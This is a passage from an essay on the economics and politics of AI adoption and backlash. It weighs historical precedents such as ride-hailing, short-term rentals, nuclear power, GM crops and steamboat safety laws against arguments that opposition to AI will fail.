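The economist Joshua Gans draws a different lesson from the way regulators learn as a technology spreads. He argues that if harm shows up only in use, holding a technology back also delays the knowledge that would justify restricting it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models this over two periods. In each period, full adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if the technology turns out to be harmful, a larger damage *d*. The regulator initially puts the probability that the technology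 is harmful at μ, and values the second period at a fraction δ of the first.

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, the chance of harm is 40 per cent and δ is 0.9. A regulator who expected to learn nothing would refuse the technology, because its expected value in each period is 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.2. But in the model, a period of full adoption reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful. If it is, the regulator withdraws it, and if it is not, everyone enjoys the benefit again. The total is now

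*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b* = −0.2 + 0.54 = 0.34,

so trying the technology is worthwhile, even though the regulator expects to lose by it at first.

The answer changes if nobody can withdraw the technology. With the same numbers, full adoption would be worth −0.38, and the regulator should refuse it. If the chance of harm were 35 per cent, the best choice would be to allow a little under half of full adoption, which would reveal some harms while limiting the damage. Where laboratory tests can detect the harm without anyone using the technology, there is no reason to hurry. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assumed this kind of learning in the study that Gans was answering, and concluded that delay is often wise.

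The earlier technologies support Gans's account of how people learn, since researchers could study Airbnb's effect on rents and childhood cancer near phone masts only after Airbnb and the masts had spread widely. But the mast study appeared more than a decade after British parents began to protest, whereas in Gans's model the answer arrives after one period. A technology that spreads in two years can be in wide use long before researchers finish collecting data.

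Withdrawing a technology also gets harder with time, for the reasons Callander gives. Germany could end UberPop with little disruption because few Germans relied on it. Gans's case for speed is therefore strongest early on, or for uses of AI that a government can switch off, such as a chatbot in schools. It is weak for AI models that anyone can download, because no government can recall the copies.

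His model also adds everyone's gains and losses together. In New York, the gains went mostly to passengers, and much of the loss fell on people who had borrowed to buy taxi medallions. A trial period that teaches regulators something and benefits a city as a whole can still ruin some of its residents.

### How much a few cases can show

Four technologies are too few to separate the effect of speed from the effects of their other differences. AI spread fastest, but it also has the most data centres, the gloomiest predictions from its own makers and a public that already distrusted technology companies. Phones spread slowly at first, but they also cost thousands of dollars then. Any of these differences could explain the results just as well as speed.

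The choice of cases is also a problem. People remember phones, Uber and Airbnb in this debate because each provoked a fight. Looking only at such cases leaves out several technologies that spread quickly without a backlash. Email, for example, reached most American offices within a few years and drew little public protest.

Comparing places is more informative because there are more of them and the technology is the same, but opposition can also slow the technology's spread. A good test would measure how quickly Uber or Airbnb grew in several hundred cities before anyone tried to restrict it, then see whether cities with faster growth had more protests and stricter rules. It would also need a cause of faster growth that was unrelated to local politics. Economists found one for Airbnb by using Google searches and the location of tourist sights.

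## What the precedents can and cannot tell us about AI

People usually cite these histories to argue that opposition to AI will fail. Transformer, an online publication about AI, makes the case at length. Its first example is Filippo de Strata, a monk in Venice who urged the city's ruler to act against the printing press in the 1470s. De Strata complained that cheap books let young girls read Ovid, and that printers were ruining scribes like himself. The ruler ignored him. Transformer sees similar moral or economic complaints in opposition to newspapers, radio and textile machines, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

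1. New technologies have repeatedly met moral alarm and protests from the workers they threatened.
2. Far more people gained from each technology than lost by it, and the gains were large enough for the winners to ignore the losers.
3. Hardly any group of workers has ever blocked a technology entirely in the long run.
4. AI will follow the same pattern. It may cost junior lawyers work, for example, but most people will notice only that legal advice is cheaper.

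Transformer concludes that the economic backlash against AI will be noisy and "ultimately fruitless". But few opponents in the cases compared here were trying to block a technology entirely. New York's tenants and hotel workers failed by the standard in the third premise, because Airbnb kept growing elsewhere, but they won a law that removed about nine in ten of the city's short-term Airbnb listings.

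The losers can also be right even when they are outnumbered. Transformer acknowledges that for about three decades before the 1840s, British productivity and profits rose while wages and living standards did not. A textile worker aged 30 in 1812 would have been nearly 60 when that period ended.

### Technologies that opponents held back

Printing, mechanical looms, radio and television all survived, so they cannot show how often opposition succeeds. Drawing conclusions only from survivors is called survivorship bias. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper on how soon AI might match human abilities, points out that people have invented many technologies that they never deployed, or only partly deployed, because of safety concerns, taboos or chance.

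Nuclear power is a large example. A utility finished building the Shoreham plant on Long Island in the 1980s but never ran it commercially, because of local opposition. Regulators later licensed 14 new American reactors, but companies built only two. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The pseudonymous blogger transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, also blames competition from natural gas and flat demand for electricity, and finds it hard to rank the causes. Hess (2026), in *The nuclear lobby getting cold feet about public acceptance?*, divides people in the industry into those who think the greatest challenge is economics and those who think it is public acceptance. The two are connected, because protests that delay a plant also make it more expensive.

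Farmers adopted genetically modified crops widely in the United States but grew few of them in Europe. Biologists paused their own genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and resumed them under guidelines agreed after a conference at Asilomar in 1975, according to *Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress*. American regulators cleared the first engineered crop, a tomato, in 1992, and modified varieties now make up more than 90 per cent of American maize and soya. The EU has approved almost none for cultivation since 1998. Its farmers grow one modified maize, mostly in Spain, though the EU imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed. Marc Tarpenning, a co-founder of Tesla, calls the European reaction a painful example of harmful fear. Scientific reviews have found the modified foods on sale as safe to eat as ordinary ones, but many opponents also object to seed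 companies' control over farming, which food safety reviews do not cover.

From 1865, British law limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a person to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a student note in the *Washington University Law Review*, Lindsey (2026) recounts that heavy steam engines had already caused deaths, and that carriage operators and railway companies lobbied for limits. Parliament freed light vehicles from these rules in 1896 and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour. Many writers say Britain lost its early lead in car-making because the rules held back motor vehicles, though Lindsey does not try to prove it.

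Opponents did not permanently stop any of these technologies everywhere, so Transformer's third premise holds as worded. But they kept modified crops out of most European fields for more than 25 years and cars off British roads for about 30. A similar result would be a major success for opponents of AI. Also, the people who fought reactors and modified crops were mostly neighbours and consumers, whereas the premise is about workers.

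### When the alarm was right

Some of Transformer's readers replied that a fear can be old and still be correct. One coined the term "Ad Normalis fallacy" for the belief that people needn't worry about a new technology because earlier worries about an older one turned out to be unfounded. This reader thought people accept the older technology because they grew up with it, and that nobody ever decided it was a good idea. Another argued that Plato was wrong to fear writing but that critics of social media algorithms were essentially right.

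Steamboats are better evidence, because Lindsey can point to the deaths. In April 1838 the *Moselle*'s boilers exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a safety law that July but left each local inspector to decide what counted as safe. In 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire near New York with about 500 people and two lifeboats on board, and at least 70 died. Congress responded within weeks by requiring boiler tests and licences for pilots and engineers, but enforcement remained local. In 1865 more than 1,700 people died when a badly repaired boiler exploded on the overloaded *Sultana*. Congress did not create a national inspection service with power to limit passenger numbers until 1871.

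Critics of steamboats were right about the danger, and they got safer boats, though only after 33 years and thousands of deaths. They would count as failures if we judged them only by whether they stopped the technology, because steamboats remained in use.

People have feared that writing, printing and the internet would weaken their minds. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue that so many failed predictions should lower the probability anyone assigns to the next one. But they add that earlier tools stored and spread human reasoning, while AI can do some of the reasoning itself. One early sign of change is that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release, though programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats.

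Lists of false alarms also have a selection problem, because people collect the alarms that now look silly. Lists of technology panics seldom include the physician Alice Hamilton's 1925 warning that adding lead to petrol would poison the public. She was right, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

### Would users defend AI companies?

Uber's passengers helped it defeat New York's first attempt at a cap. Platform power depends on customers who both rely on a service and love it. Many people now rely on AI, but fewer seem to love it. In an essay recommended by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the journalist Nilay Patel discusses why AI is unpopular even as use of ChatGPT soars. He thinks that people in the software business see the world as something to automate, and that most other people do not want this.

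Some users are strongly attached to a chatbot. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. But these users were pressuring OpenAI, not a politician who had threatened it.

People can also use AI and want stricter rules for the companies that make it. An illustrator can, without inconsistency, use an image generator and want payment for the pictures it was trained on. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book about AI in the creative industries, compares a survey of creators with a British government consultation. In the survey, which the software company Adobe ran with 16,000 creators, 86 per cent used generative AI. In the consultation, 88 per cent of the roughly 10,000 people who answered through its website wanted AI companies to obtain a licence for all the copyrighted work they use.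 Only 3 per cent backed the government's preferred plan, under which companies could use a work unless its owner opted out. Adobe sells AI tools, and people who answer consultations tend to have strong views, so neither figure represents all creators.

Whether users mobilise will depend on what a government tries to restrict. Refusing a data centre or making a company pay for a licence does not cut users off from a service, but a ban on chatbots would. Italy came nearest to a ban in 2023, when an order from its privacy regulator led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about a month. The deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called the order disproportionate, and the service returned after OpenAI changed its privacy practices. AI companies may therefore have platform power against a ban on a popular chatbot, but they have little against most of the restrictions governments are considering.

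### Rules on places and intermediaries

Governments mostly left mobile phones and Airbnb legal but regulated where people could use them and the intermediary companies, with rules for mast sites, cars, classrooms, flats and booking sites. This lesson applies well to AI, where the most successful opposition has concerned data centres and schools. The industry's only win in the November 2026 votes was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of 794 people. According to nuclear-news' *America's AI backlash will change the world* (2026), which carries a report from *The Telegraph*, about 325 voters there rejected a measure that might have affected a $3 billion project nearby.

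But a data centre is less closely tied to its service than a tourist flat is. Closing an illegal flat to tourists ends the nuisance for its neighbours. Refusing permission for a data centre may only move it to another county, and the AI will have the same effect on jobs and schoolwork wherever the centre is built.

Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) therefore proposes rules for the companies that control what AI developers need, such as chips, cloud computing and the models themselves. Its precedent is the 1996 Telecommunications Act, which also limited towns' control over phone masts. Congress made established telephone companies open their networks to competitors rather than trying to predict the technology. Brookings likewise wants AI companies to give others fair access, and wants regulators to audit the results. It admits that the precedent is mixed, because telephone and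 cable companies merged into a few giants anyway. Brookings' donors include Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would have to comply with such rules.

Other proposals would control advanced chips much as governments control uranium. Hatz reports that chips suit this approach because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. But they are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect than uranium. Nuclear technology also has no direct parallel to the release of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which lets other people copy and run the model.

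### Breaking the rules early

In *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative* (2025), an article for the US National Academy of Engineering, Alondra Nelson compares AI companies with ride-hailing companies. Nelson, a sociologist who led the White House science office under President Biden, rejects the idea that law simply cannot keep up with technology. She argues that ride-hailing companies deliberately operated outside taxi rules, then said their service was too new for those rules to apply. In her view, AI companies also try to set the terms of their own regulation.

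AI developers, like Uber, seem to have gained time by going ahead without waiting for legal approval. They trained their models on copyrighted work before courts had decided whether this was legal. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading books from pirate sites, but it did not have to withdraw its models. Uber had similarly paid drivers' fines and kept operating. The comparison is not exact, because UberPop clearly broke existing licensing laws in several countries, whereas the law on AI training was unsettled. In the Anthropic case, the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

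The loss of trust is harder to measure. Uber's scandals helped its opponents in New York in 2018, but it remained a very large business. AI companies also inherited distrust that other companies had earned. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, quoted in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), said that many Americans, judging by the last 20 years of technology, doubt they will be among the winners. If so, people would have been suspicious of AI companies even if the companies had followed every rule.

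Nelson proposes applying existing law first, because it is the quickest tool. American agencies have already applied laws on fraud and disability discrimination to AI. She would then add new laws where AI requires them, and revise the rules regularly, the way developers update software.

### Caution from officials and warnings from makers

In the experiments on mobile phones, official advice to take precautions made people slightly more worried. With AI, many of the most alarming warnings come from people in the industry. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to *AI apocalypse now?* (Muldowney, 2026), this warning reached the general public, unlike earlier ones, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon called for slower development.

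Pew's October survey, a few weeks later, found more Americans worried about the speed of AI than in February. That fits the idea that warnings raise alarm, but data centres were also in the news, and most of the rise in general concern about AI came in 2023. In a statement that August, quoted by Willison, Amodei had said that warnings by AI leaders were not the main cause of the public's negative view. He called it "a crisis of trust" that went back decades, and said the industry would win trust by curing cancer, not by promising to. He has an interest in saying so, but distrust of technology companies had already grown before ChatGPT.

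The mobile phone experiments give little guidance here, because people may react differently to advice about AI.

The makers of phones, Uber and Airbnb did not warn that their products might kill everyone. Scientists have sometimes given such warnings, as biologists did before the Asilomar conference. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb. Companies are much less likely to warn about a product they are selling.

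Muldowney describes a suspicion that AI companies want to shape the rules in their own favour, or to sell protection against dangers they exaggerate. Lindsey gives the precedent of America's big meatpackers, which opposed federal inspection until Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) damaged public trust in their products. They then supported it, provided that taxpayers paid for the inspectors. The rules burdened smaller competitors more, but they also gave the public inspected meat. A company can gain from a rule that people need, so its self-interest does not show that its warning is false.

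### Who feels threatened

Transformer accepts that an important difference between AI and textile machinery is that AI threatens people with political influence. Most workers who lost out in the industrial revolution had little, but lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers are a larger share of the population than ever before and help to shape politics and the news. One reader thought these professions could slow a technology far more effectively than the Luddites or medieval scribes could. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) urges journalists, academics and lawmakers to use their influence to make technology serve everyone.

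This weakens the second premise, that the winners far outnumber the losers. If AI affects most occupations, many people who benefit from cheaper legal advice will also fear for their own jobs. Transformer itself predicts that opposition will grow with the amount of labour AI can save. Still, members of a profession may not act together. A law firm's partners may profit from software that does the work of junior lawyers, and both groups may use it.

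### Avoiding AI and undoing its harms

People who disliked Uber could take the bus, but AI is harder to avoid because it now appears in search results, workplace software and much of what people read online. Willison described how Chad Whitacre, a software developer, announced his retirement in a typewritten letter in May 2026, saying that he wanted to become "AI Amish". To avoid AI, he gave up his career and most of the internet. People who lived beside phone masts or tourist flats could not easily avoid them either, but AI puts many more people in that position.

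Some feared harms from AI might also be permanent. New York allowed Airbnb to grow for 15 years and still removed most of its short-term listings within months. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments may become unable to restrain AI, even if they later agree that they should. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing, researchers are publishing ways to train models across scattered computers, and companies are trying to automate AI research. Nobody knows which level of ability would be too dangerous, so governments might recognise that level only after a system had passed it.

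*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model of this problem. In the model, people learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting while research continues. Developing it is risky because they cannot reverse it, but waiting delays benefits they want soon. Waiting also keeps open the choice to stop later if the technology proves too dangerous. This option is worth nothing if the technology is certain to be safe, but a great deal if there is a real chance of disaster. Caution can also be mistaken. According to the paper, the 2023 call to pause the largest AI experiments now seems premature, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm.

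Most complaints about AI concern practices that people could change later. A school can stop using a chatbot, and a state can change how it divides the cost of power lines. The history of ride-hailing and short-term rentals remains a fair guide to these complaints. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops are closer precedents for a released model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because their critics also feared harms that nobody could reverse, such as radioactive contamination and the spread of engineered genes.

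### Using history to write rules

Scholars draw on very different historical precedents for AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes one book that draws on the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet, another that draws on aviation and atomic energy, and a third that draws on a thousand years of economic history. The choice matters because a reader who starts with in vitro fertilisation will probably expect a calmer outcome than one who starts with the atomic bomb.

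Lindsey uses older laws to criticise SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Computing gets cheaper every year, so training a model of the same size would soon have cost less than $100 million, and the bill would no longer have covered it. From 2027 an agency could have changed the calculation threshold, but not the cost threshold. DeepSeek's R1 model needed an estimated 3 per cent of the 10²⁶ calculations and still beat leading models from a few months earlier on one test. Lindsey compares the bill's focus on a model's inputs rather than its abilities with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. That law made manufacturers list a medicine's ingredients truthfully, but let them keep making dubious claims about what it could cure.

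Lindsey's examples seem to support opposite policies. The first steamboat law was too vague to work, while the road law was too precise and soon held one-ton cars to limits meant for 14-ton traction engines. He proposes a permanent body of experts that can update detailed rules and regulate how people use the technology, as the steamboat inspectors did from 1871. But he chose most of his cases because the laws failed, and one successful steamboat agency is weak evidence that the same design would work for AI.

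Hatz's review of nuclear comparisons is more explicit about such limits. The scholars she reviews note that we can never observe what would have happened otherwise, that a single case proves little, and that the surviving records may be biased. She adds that AI changes so fast that the most relevant comparison may change before researchers finish studying it.

She still finds practical warnings in the nuclear record. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead. According to one study in her review, rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. That warning applies if governments still distrust a rival that is ahead, even if AI does not resemble a bomb.
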